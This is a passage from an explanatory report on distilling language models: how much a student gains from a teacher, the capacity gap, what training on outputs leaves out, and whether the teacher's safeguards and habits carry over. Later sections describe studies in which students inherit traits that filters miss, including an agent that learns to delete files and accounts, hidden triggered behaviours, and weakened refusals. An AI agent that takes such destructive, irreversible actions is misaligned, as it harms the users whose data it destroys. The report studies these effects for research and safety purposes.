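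To calculate how much of R1's lead a student gained, we need the student's scores from before distillation. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested the plain Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights. It scored 16.8% on AIME, 70.1% on MATH and 34.9% on GPQA. Alibaba also publishes a version trained further to follow instructions, and Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, list its scores on the same tests as 26.7%, 84.0% and 49.0%. The next table uses both as starting points for the 32-billion student.

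| Test | Share of R1's score | Share of R1's lead over the base model | Share of R1's lead over the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| MATH | 97% | 89% | 77% |
| GPQA | 87% | 74% | 58% |

The results for one student range from 58% to 97%. These figures are approximate because the groups tested the models under somewhat different conditions. DeepSeek started from the base model, so the middle column best describes what its training achieved. But Alibaba's instruction tuning raised Qwen's GPQA score by 14 points without R1, and the last column excludes those points from R1's contribution.

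### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

To test whether R1's students could have done as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model using only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training of the 32-billion base model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
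| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by a wide margin on AIME and LiveCodeBench and a narrow one on MATH. The model that learned without a teacher did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of similar scale.

Reinforcement learning worked much better on a larger model than on smaller ones. DeepSeek used it to raise an early version of R1 from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, with no worked examples to learn from. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress with the same approach, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Another 7-billion-weight model improved with reinforcement learning, but only to 22.3%, while R1's student of that size reached 55.5%. A small model may therefore be able to use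 a way of reasoning that it would be very unlikely to discover on its own.

The comparison leaves out what R1 cost to train. Leaving it out makes sense for an outsider who can query a teacher that another company paid to train, but DeepSeek had to build R1 first. *DeepSeek-R1* also concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

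### Imitations of ChatGPT in 2023

Two years before R1, distillation looked much less effective, despite some favorable reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by spring 2023 several groups had trained open-weight models on its answers. Some groups reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, and one model, Vicuna, supposedly had 90% of its quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitations of ChatGPT. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation, without being told which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

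On tests with known answers, the imitation models gained almost nothing in general knowledge or programming from training on the conversations, and some scores fell. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20% to 15%, which left it further behind ChatGPT's 31%.

The imitations had learned how ChatGPT writes. Before training, the original model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81%, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did. The proportion of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, one imitation wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. The raters were not experts and often missed such mistakes. The Tanegashima smiths' early guns also closely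 resembled the originals, but customers would have noticed that the breech was open.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these instead raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT with far less data. Part of this gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, since 6,000 examples can cover few of the facts in Wikipedia.

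Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pre-training, and that training on a modest number of answers mainly teaches it to use what it already has. A larger base model improved the results much more than extra conversations did. They also warned that imitating a better model can do harm, because a student that learns to answer confidently beyond its knowledge may be learning to guess.

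### Small sets of reasoning traces

In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues wrote or collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models answer them, and selected 1,000 of the resulting examples. The Gemini API still returned the model's reasoning traces at that time. They trained the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 chips, and called the result s1.

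On AIME, s1 solved 15 of the 30 problems, compared with 8 before training and 18 for its teacher, so training closed 70% of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised its score to 17 without any more training. Whenever s1 was about to stop reasoning, their program removed the marker that ends the trace and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and often check its work. In one case, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and found three. Doing this too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

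An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem, even if the answer was wrong. They chose the questions more carefully, removing any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, spreading the rest across 50 subjects and favouring those with long traces. The student solved only 11 AIME problems when trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 raised that to 16 but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

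The project cost more than the 1,000 examples make it appear. Muennighoff and colleagues used trace length to select them, so they first needed traces for all 59,000 questions. AIME is also a very small test. They calculated that the true effect of training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

Hu and colleagues did not select their examples. They had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on all the answers, right or wrong. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, an outsider could have bought them for about $140 at $15 per million tokens. The final version of the study is titled *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026).

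| Training of the 32-billion base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 8.3 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| 920 answers from R1 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 93.8 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 17,000 problems (DAPO) | 50.6 | 32.9 | 68.0 | 48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 57,000 problems (ORZ) | 41.9 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 57.7 |

DAPO and ORZ were among the best open models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. The student trained on 920 examples beat both on all four tests, though DAPO's MATH score was low partly because it had learned to give only whole numbers as answers. The student also came surprisingly close to DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, which had learned from nearly nine hundred times as many examples. It was 11 points behind on AIME 2024, 2 on GPQA and less than 1 on MATH.

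#### Why so few examples were enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned to reason from the huge amount of reasoning in its trillions of tokens of pre-training data, and that the 1,000 examples "activated" this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and treats s1's success as showing that the ability was latent in the weights. The experiment fits that explanation but does not prove it, because nobody looked for the ability inside the model before training it on the 1,000 examples.

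The GPQA scores are better evidence. Hu and colleagues' 920 examples were all mathematics problems, yet the student gained 25 points on questions about biology, physics and chemistry. It can hardly have learned that much science from them, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. Some of the gain probably came from learning how to take tests, since a plain base model may be bad at them. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 49.0% without training on R1's outputs, which leaves about 11 points that are harder to explain by test-taking skill.

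Hu and colleagues also found that the student, like R1, very often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", usually when expressing doubt about a step or changing its approach. The base model and the models trained by reinforcement learning rarely used these words and tended to start with one method and follow it step by step.

To test whether the words mattered, Hu and colleagues prevented the student from producing them. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH, where problems are easier and a first attempt more often succeeds. The student also got around the ban, in one solution by switching to Chinese, where it wrote that its method might take too long and that there might be a better one. This suggests that it had learned more than a habit of writing certain words. GPT-4o counted how often the student tried a different approach and how often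 it checked its own reasoning. Each happened nearly eight times per AIME solution without the ban and about four and a half times with it.

These counts do not show that the two habits caused the better scores. The student's AIME solutions averaged about 14,000 tokens, twelve times as long as the base model's, so they had more room for everything, including plain calculation. Banning common words such as "but" may also harm a model in ways unrelated to doubt. Still, the ban had its largest effects on the hardest tests, where the ability to abandon a bad approach should matter most.

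These results conflict less with those of 2023 than they first seem to. Gudibande and colleagues' best base model had 13 billion weights and much weaker pre-training, and ChatGPT's conversational answers rarely showed how to work through a hard problem. By 2025, students started with much more ability and learned from text that showed how to use it. Because both changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But if the latent-ability explanation is right, some of the ability that seems to come from the teacher was already in the student, and a copier with a poor base model could not expect the same results from the same thousand traces.

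### Teachers that are too strong

Past a certain point, a better teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied it at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They trained students to match their teachers' probabilities on ordinary web text, and measured each model by its loss in predicting that text. They found that a formula could predict a student's loss to within about 1%. With the more complicated part shortened to a single factor m, it is:

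L_S = L_T + m × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a large student with plenty of data ends up with a loss close to its teacher's.

The capacity gap comes from m, which grows as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could have learned without it. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises m. At first L_T falls by more than m rises, so the student improves. Eventually m rises by more than L_T falls, and the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions have become too hard for it to match.

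Busbridge and colleagues at Apple argue that the mismatch between teacher and student is in how well each can learn, and that size is only part of this. In their experiments, two teachers of different sizes but with the same loss produced equally good students. An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), had proposed a simple rule for finding the best teacher size for a student of any given size. In Apple's results, such a rule works only when the teachers' training balances size and data in the usual way.

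The formula also shows when distillation saves compute. If the teacher already exists, or will teach many students, distillation takes less compute than ordinary training up to a limit that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does just as well. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to use all its compute to train the student directly. An outsider who distils another company's model benefits from the first case, because the teacher already exists and the outsider pays only to use it.

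These experiments, though, used the teacher's full probabilities and not just its text. The best-known evidence of a capacity gap in students that learn to reason from text is *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which found that small students often learned more from short, simple solutions than from a strong teacher's long reasoning. The gap was usually larger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and for general models than for those with extra training in mathematics.

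Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the gap exists but doubt that it matters much in practice. They repeated some of the 2025 experiments and added the students' scores before distillation, which had been missing. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse at mathematics, so the earlier experiments had mostly compared how much harm different teachers did. The students were recent Qwen models that could already do a lot of mathematics, and learning to copy another model's solutions may have overwritten some of that ability.

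They also object to how the earlier study chose its training problems. It kept only those that both teachers had solved, so that any difference between the students would come from the style of the solutions. That is sensible for an experiment, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is that it can solve harder problems. Someone who wants a good student would use every problem the teacher can solve.

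Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, they saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation consistently helped, but they saw such signs in only 2 of 10 when they compared a teacher that reasons at length with one that gives short solutions. Where one teacher was much better at a task, such as alphabetizing words, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. The stronger teacher solved more problems on these tasks, so it supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many training examples.

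This evidence is fairly limited because Kajitsuka and colleagues trained each student only once and tested it on about 100 questions per task. Chance could account for some of the differences. Their advice is still sensible. They recommend checking that distillation improves the student at all and, if one teacher is clearly better, using that one.

The finding that distillation can do harm seems to conflict with s1, which started from the same family of instruction-tuned models and improved a great deal. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues removed the problems the student could already solve, while the repeated experiments used a standard training set that presumably included many problems the larger students could solve without help. A student gains little from copying solutions to such problems and may lose its own way of solving them.

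### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether AI companies with about a tenth of their leading rivals' compute could keep up by training on the rivals' outputs. It guessed that distillation could reduce the compute such a company needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not the full tenfold. It called the evidence patchy, and each piece has problems.

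Epoch AI compared R1's students with ordinary Qwen2.5 models. It estimated that an ordinary model would have needed several times as much pre-training to match the students' scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. Epoch AI found it suspicious that the two estimates differed so much.

Much of the MATH saving probably has little to do with R1. Scores on that test are close to the maximum, where a large increase in pre-training adds only a point or two, so even a small improvement looks like an enormous saving. The ordinary Qwen models had also not learned to reason at length. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.6% on MATH through reinforcement learning alone, less than 3 points below the distilled one. Most of the improvement came from learning to reason, which the model could do without a teacher, although with more compute.

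Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several methods its developers used, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have produced in that case.

Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the full models that taught them. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. However, this kind of evidence misled people in 2023, when raters could not tell a good answer from a confident imitation, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests. OpenAI can also use its own models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which are unavailable to outsiders.

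The three comparisons measure slightly different things: estimated pre-training compute, number of tokens and number of weights. In ordinary training, compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so a model with a third of the weights needs about a third of the compute to train on the same number of tokens. But developers often train small models on more tokens to make up for their size, which reduces the saving.

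Epoch AI warns that students lose ability as they get smaller, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. It also notes that a company can withhold its best model from customers, so outsiders can't train on its answers, and that a distiller still has to pay for the student's own reinforcement learning.

Its warning about tests applies to nearly every number here. Developers may tune a distilled model to a few well-known tests, and such a model, which people in the field call "benchmaxxed", does worse at other things. The mini models often do badly on questions that require recalling a lot of facts. This can happen without any intent to deceive. DeepSeek trained R1's students mainly on mathematics and programming problems, and most of the tests it reported were in the same two subjects. Hu and colleagues trained on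 forty years of AIME problems and then tested on the next two years. Their student also did well on GPQA and another mathematics competition, so it had not just learned one exam. But all these tests have short questions with definite answers, so they give little idea of how a student would do on a week-long programming project or in a field where nobody had collected the teacher's answers.

If the saving is threefold, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could work as though it had almost a third. The saving would apply only to abilities the teacher already has, so the company would still have just a tenth of its rival's compute for developing anything beyond them.

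## What training on outputs leaves out and what it carries unasked

A developer that wants its model to surpass the teacher model needs what the owner used to build the teacher, not just the teacher's answers, and an API provides almost none of that. Training on the answers can also pass on habits that nobody asked for.

### What the student's maker does not receive

The owner keeps the weights, so the distiller has to start from a model of its own. The distiller doesn't get the training data either. The teacher model's answers contain many facts from that data, but only those the distiller's prompts happen to elicit.

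The outputs also leave out the training recipe, which includes the order of the training stages, the mix of data in each and many settings. *DeepSeek-R1*, which is unusually open about its recipe, describes a setting that limits how far each round of reinforcement learning can change the model. If it is too low, the model learns less than it should, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. A customer could not work out the right value from R1's solutions.

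Reinforcement learning also requires many tasks, environments, and graders that are hard to exploit. An environment is a workspace where a model attempts a task, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix. A grader is the program or model that scores the attempt. DeepSeek graded maths answers against known solutions and ran code on prepared test cases. It avoided using a second model to grade reasoning, because the model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

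The answers also don't show which experiments failed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research. A rival that knew the results could skip the failures and reach the same point for a fraction of the cost, but a distiller learns only that something worked. Finding out what worked can be expensive because, as Epoch AI points out, testing whether a method works at a larger scale often takes a lot of compute.

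| What the teacher's owner has | What a distiller can use instead |
|---|---|
| The weights | Its own base model or an open-weight one |
| The training data | Web text, books and the teacher's answers |
| The recipe | Published papers, new staff and its own experiments |
| Environments | Its own, perhaps with tasks that the teacher wrote |
| Graders | Answer keys, test programs or the teacher itself |
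| Knowledge of failed experiments | New staff and its own failures |
| Compute | Chips that it buys or rents |

The teacher can also help create tasks and grade answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning, and that some distillers try to generate tens of thousands of different tasks. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek. That is far fewer than the millions of attempts in a large reinforcement learning run, but a distiller can use a teacher's scores to train its own grader. DeepSeek trained R1's safety grader on 106,000 labelled responses, and 150,000 exchanges could supply that many labels. The distiller would still have to build and run the environments.

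### Whether a developer needs a teacher at all

Because so much is missing, some people doubt that Chinese AI companies owe much to distillation, and expect them to do nearly as well without it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers use distilled answers mainly to give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning.
2. The large gains come from the reinforcement learning itself, in which the model trains on its own scored attempts and not on another model's answers.
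3. A model can find a starting point without a teacher. If it solves a problem even occasionally, the developer can keep the successful attempts and train on those.
4. Finding a starting point is rarely the hard part. Varied environments and reliable graders are harder, and a developer has to learn to build them for itself.

A developer without a teacher could also pay human experts to write worked solutions, though this is slower and more expensive.

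The best evidence for the third premise is R1-Zero, the early version of R1 that DeepSeek trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. The base model had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. It earned rewards for a correct answer and for following this format. It attempted each question 16 times, and the training program compared the attempts with one another:

A = (r − m) / s

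Here r is the reward for one attempt, m is the average reward for the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct attempt gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the program has no correct attempt to make more likely.

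R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without seeing examples of either during this training. However, *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can do without deliberately copied reasoning, but not that it can do without other models' text. This limit may matter little to a company that loses access to an API, because it can still train on those web pages.

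R1's training suggests how much a good starting point helps. DeepSeek went back to the same base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The table shows percentage scores at several stages. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AlpacaEval compares its answers with another model's on everyday requests.

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
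|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after the first examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero had started at 15.6% on AIME. A few thousand examples took the same base model to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from millions of attempts. Yet the two models scored almost the same on AIME by the end of training, and R1-Zero did slightly better on GPQA. So in mathematics, with a base model this large, good examples saved a lot of work but hardly changed the final result. They mattered more for everyday use, because R1-Zero was poor at following instructions and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

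A weaker model needs the starting point more. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is about 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1%, and 81% when p is 10%. A student whose success rate on a typical hard problem rises from 0.1% to 10% can therefore learn from about fifty times as many questions. This may be why DeepSeek's smaller models made so little progress with reinforcement learning alone.

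The fourth premise is weaker if Anthropic's allegations are right, because a company that uses Claude to write tasks and grade answers is also getting help with the hard part. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. DeepSeek found it difficult to build a reliable grader for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-labelled examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each attempt took too long to test, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's previous model. Examples from a stronger model may be more useful in these areas than in mathematics.

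A developer with a large base model and plenty of compute could probably keep improving its model without a teacher, but more slowly and at greater cost. A smaller developer might not be able to.

### Whether the teacher's safeguards pass to the student

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, such as those that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons, but it gives no test results. The warning must be right about safeguards outside the model, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, because the teacher's answers do not include that software. These external safeguards can matter a lot for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, but much better with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system.

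Refusals are part of a model's behaviour, so a student could learn them from its teacher. But a distiller who asks for maths and programming solutions will receive few refusals and will probably throw those away. The student is then left with its earlier safety training, which distillation can weaken. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

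Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score of the distilled models fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers also tested models trained on written reasoning traces, which overlaps with distillation because the traces often come from a stronger model. These models became worse at judging when to refuse. Their toxicity scores more than doubled, yet they also refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from less than 1%.

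These comparisons are between the same student before and after distillation. They show that distillation can damage a student's existing safeguards, but they don't measure how much of the teacher's safety behaviour it picks up.

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher's skill at a task while losing some of the teacher's truthfulness and ethical judgement, because the training text contains few relevant examples. To test a repair, they gave distilled students pairs of statements, such as one about repaying borrowed money and one about never returning it, and adjusted the weights to favour the better statement while changing little else. The students' preference for the better statements improved by about 2% to 9%, and their general ability to predict text got worse by less than 2%. The paper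 does not report the teachers' scores, so its results do not show how much was lost in distillation. The largest student had only 1.2 billion weights.

A distiller can also add safeguards afterwards, as DeepSeek did with its safety grader, or train the student to avoid different things. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects. How a distilled model handles a dangerous request depends heavily on what its maker does after the copying, so Anthropic's warning is most convincing for makers that add no safeguards.

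### Caution and recklessness in correct answers

A student can pick up a teacher's attitude to risk even from answers that have nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one to accept risks to people when these helped it reach a goal and the other to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly. The resulting training text contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

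Students from three model families were trained on these answers, then tested on scenarios in which a model running some operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. A smaller Qwen student avoided the harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the reckless one. For a student from a different family, Granite, the rates were 52% and 28%.

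Much of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. These were often ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of the training, the gap between the cautious and reckless versions fell from 28 to 20 percentage points for the Qwen student and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

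Tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. Tang and Yen also tried further safety training. Training the students on example answers from a safety dataset made them avoid much less harm and comply with more harmful requests. Training them to prefer better answers over worse ones made them avoid more harm, and one of the two versions also made them refuse more harmful requests. With either version, students of the reckless teacher still avoided less harm than students of the original Qwen model.

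These teachers were deliberately extreme, and a second pair, from the Mistral family, had a weaker effect and almost none on the Granite student. The results therefore give little indication of how much Claude's caution would affect a real student. But they suggest that a distiller could copy some of that caution by accident, even if the student did not learn Claude's refusals.

### Owls in the numbers

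In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an odder result, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

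A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it love owls. For any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly Jδ, where J describes how each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

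Δθ = η JᵀJ δ

Here η sets the size of the step. To see whether the step moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δᵀΔθ = η ‖Jδ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, even if the prompt is only for numbers. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from very different weights, because the same change in outputs may then require quite different weight changes.

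Blank and colleagues found a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, and training a student on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student barely picked up the preference. They argue that different models represent the same idea in different directions. In one test, shifting an OLMo model in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had written.

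The shared starting model now looks helpful but not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models, training students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted a run as a clear success if the student was more likely to name that animal than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. The table also gives the typical increase in successful runs.

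| Teacher and student | Share of runs with a clear effect | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

These are far more successes than chance would produce, but the effect between different models is usually small. In one family of models, the researchers also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, so a filter that looked for suspicious sequences could not have caught them.

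When the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities, sharing the teacher's base model gave it no consistent advantage. An outsider who buys only text from a closed model lacks those probabilities and almost certainly has a different base model, so this form of hidden transfer should usually be weak. It is a greater concern for a company that distils its own models. Researchers have little direct evidence about the strongest systems, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves both closed frontier models and transfer between different models to future work.

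### An agent that learned to delete

A preference for owls is harmless, but an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) could learn dangerous behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to delete files and accounts. They had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files and preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool. The researchers trained a student from the same Llama model on the remaining plans.

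In 100 ambiguous test tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student could either delete something or take a reversible action like archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Some of that increase came from the style of the plans, not the teacher's habit. The plans were short and went straight to one action, and a student that learns this style has less chance to investigate before it acts. Dang and colleagues therefore trained other students on plans from harmless teachers. They also built a version of the test in which the agent could investigate first and its actions affected a simulated system.

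| Model | Destructive first choice, single plan | Destructive first choice, several steps | Something destroyed by the end, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

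The fairest comparison is with the teacher that took reversible actions, because it learned from the same tasks in the same format. Compared with that teacher, the deletion habit added about 29 percentage points in the single-plan test and 20 in the longer one. However, the students nearly always obeyed when the prompt explicitly prohibited destruction.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three students that averaged 35.5% scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Transfer from Llama to Qwen was weaker. The deletion rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three Qwen students deleted less often than the original.

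It is also unclear how the habit passed on. The filter may have helped. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so which tasks survived might carry information about the teacher that checking each plan separately would not reveal. But larger models still passed on the habit when the filter removed little, so heavy filtering cannot be the whole explanation.

### Broad habits and hidden triggers

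Some traits pass on much more easily than others. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on a set of school science questions, had it write number sequences, and trained a small Qwen student on those sequences. The student scored 56.3% on new science questions, compared with 47.4% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The same experiment with GPQA is less convincing. The teacher had been trained on the test questions themselves, but its student scored only 1.5 points higher than the ordinary teacher's student, a difference of three questions out of 198.

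If such effects occur in practice, a distilled model's test scores may be higher because of questions that appeared only in its teacher's training data. Its maker could search the distilled model's training text for those questions and find none.

By contrast, the triggered refusals that Mansurov and colleagues studied passed to students through the teachers' probabilities but hardly at all through text. Dang and colleagues likewise trained a teacher to delete things only after a particular phrase, and its students did not learn to do so, though the behavior was fairly weak even in the teacher.

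A broad habit probably passes on more easily because it slightly changes the teacher's choices almost everywhere. An outsider who has only the teacher's text is therefore more likely to pick up its general tendencies than a secret trigger. A company that distils its own model using full probabilities may pick up both.

### Odd locks and hidden habits

A copied gun can also inherit features that its maker never chose. The guns on Tanegashima had a firing mechanism, or lock, like those of guns from Malacca and Java. A smith who copied the guns closely would copy the lock too, even if a better one existed elsewhere. But he could see the lock, test it and replace it, and it affected only how the gun fired. Guns have no preferences among targets, so a copy cannot inherit any.

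The maker of a student model cannot find a deletion habit by reading the plans the student trained on, or remove it by swapping out a single part of the model. The usual way to find such a habit is to put the student in situations where it might show, but someone has to think of the right situations. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that found and blocked hidden traits without requiring anyone to specify them beforehand. Its inventors have so far tried it on only one model, with 7 billion weights, and it assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, which a teacher with a secret trigger would not do.

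## Whether the owner can stop the copying

A gunmaker loses control of a gun when he sells it, and any number of smiths can then study it. An AI company that sells access through an API keeps the model, so it can watch what customers ask for, change what they receive, and close an account or shut down the whole service.

The company also benefits from how quickly models go out of date. Matchlocks changed so little that a sample stayed useful for generations, whereas a distiller has to query each new model again. This may delay the distiller only briefly. Anthropic alleges that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The company also cannot recall answers a distiller has already saved, so it can control only future copying.

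### England's controls on exporting cannon

By the 1570s, founders in the Weald, a wooded district of Sussex and Kent, could cast iron cannon that were heavier than bronze ones but far cheaper, and foreigners were eager to buy them. Ralph Hogge, a Sussex founder who supplied the Crown, complained that his competitors were selling guns abroad, where they might end up on enemy ships. In 1574, the Privy Council, Queen Elizabeth's advisers, made the founders pledge large sums of money as a guarantee that they would not export guns without a licence.

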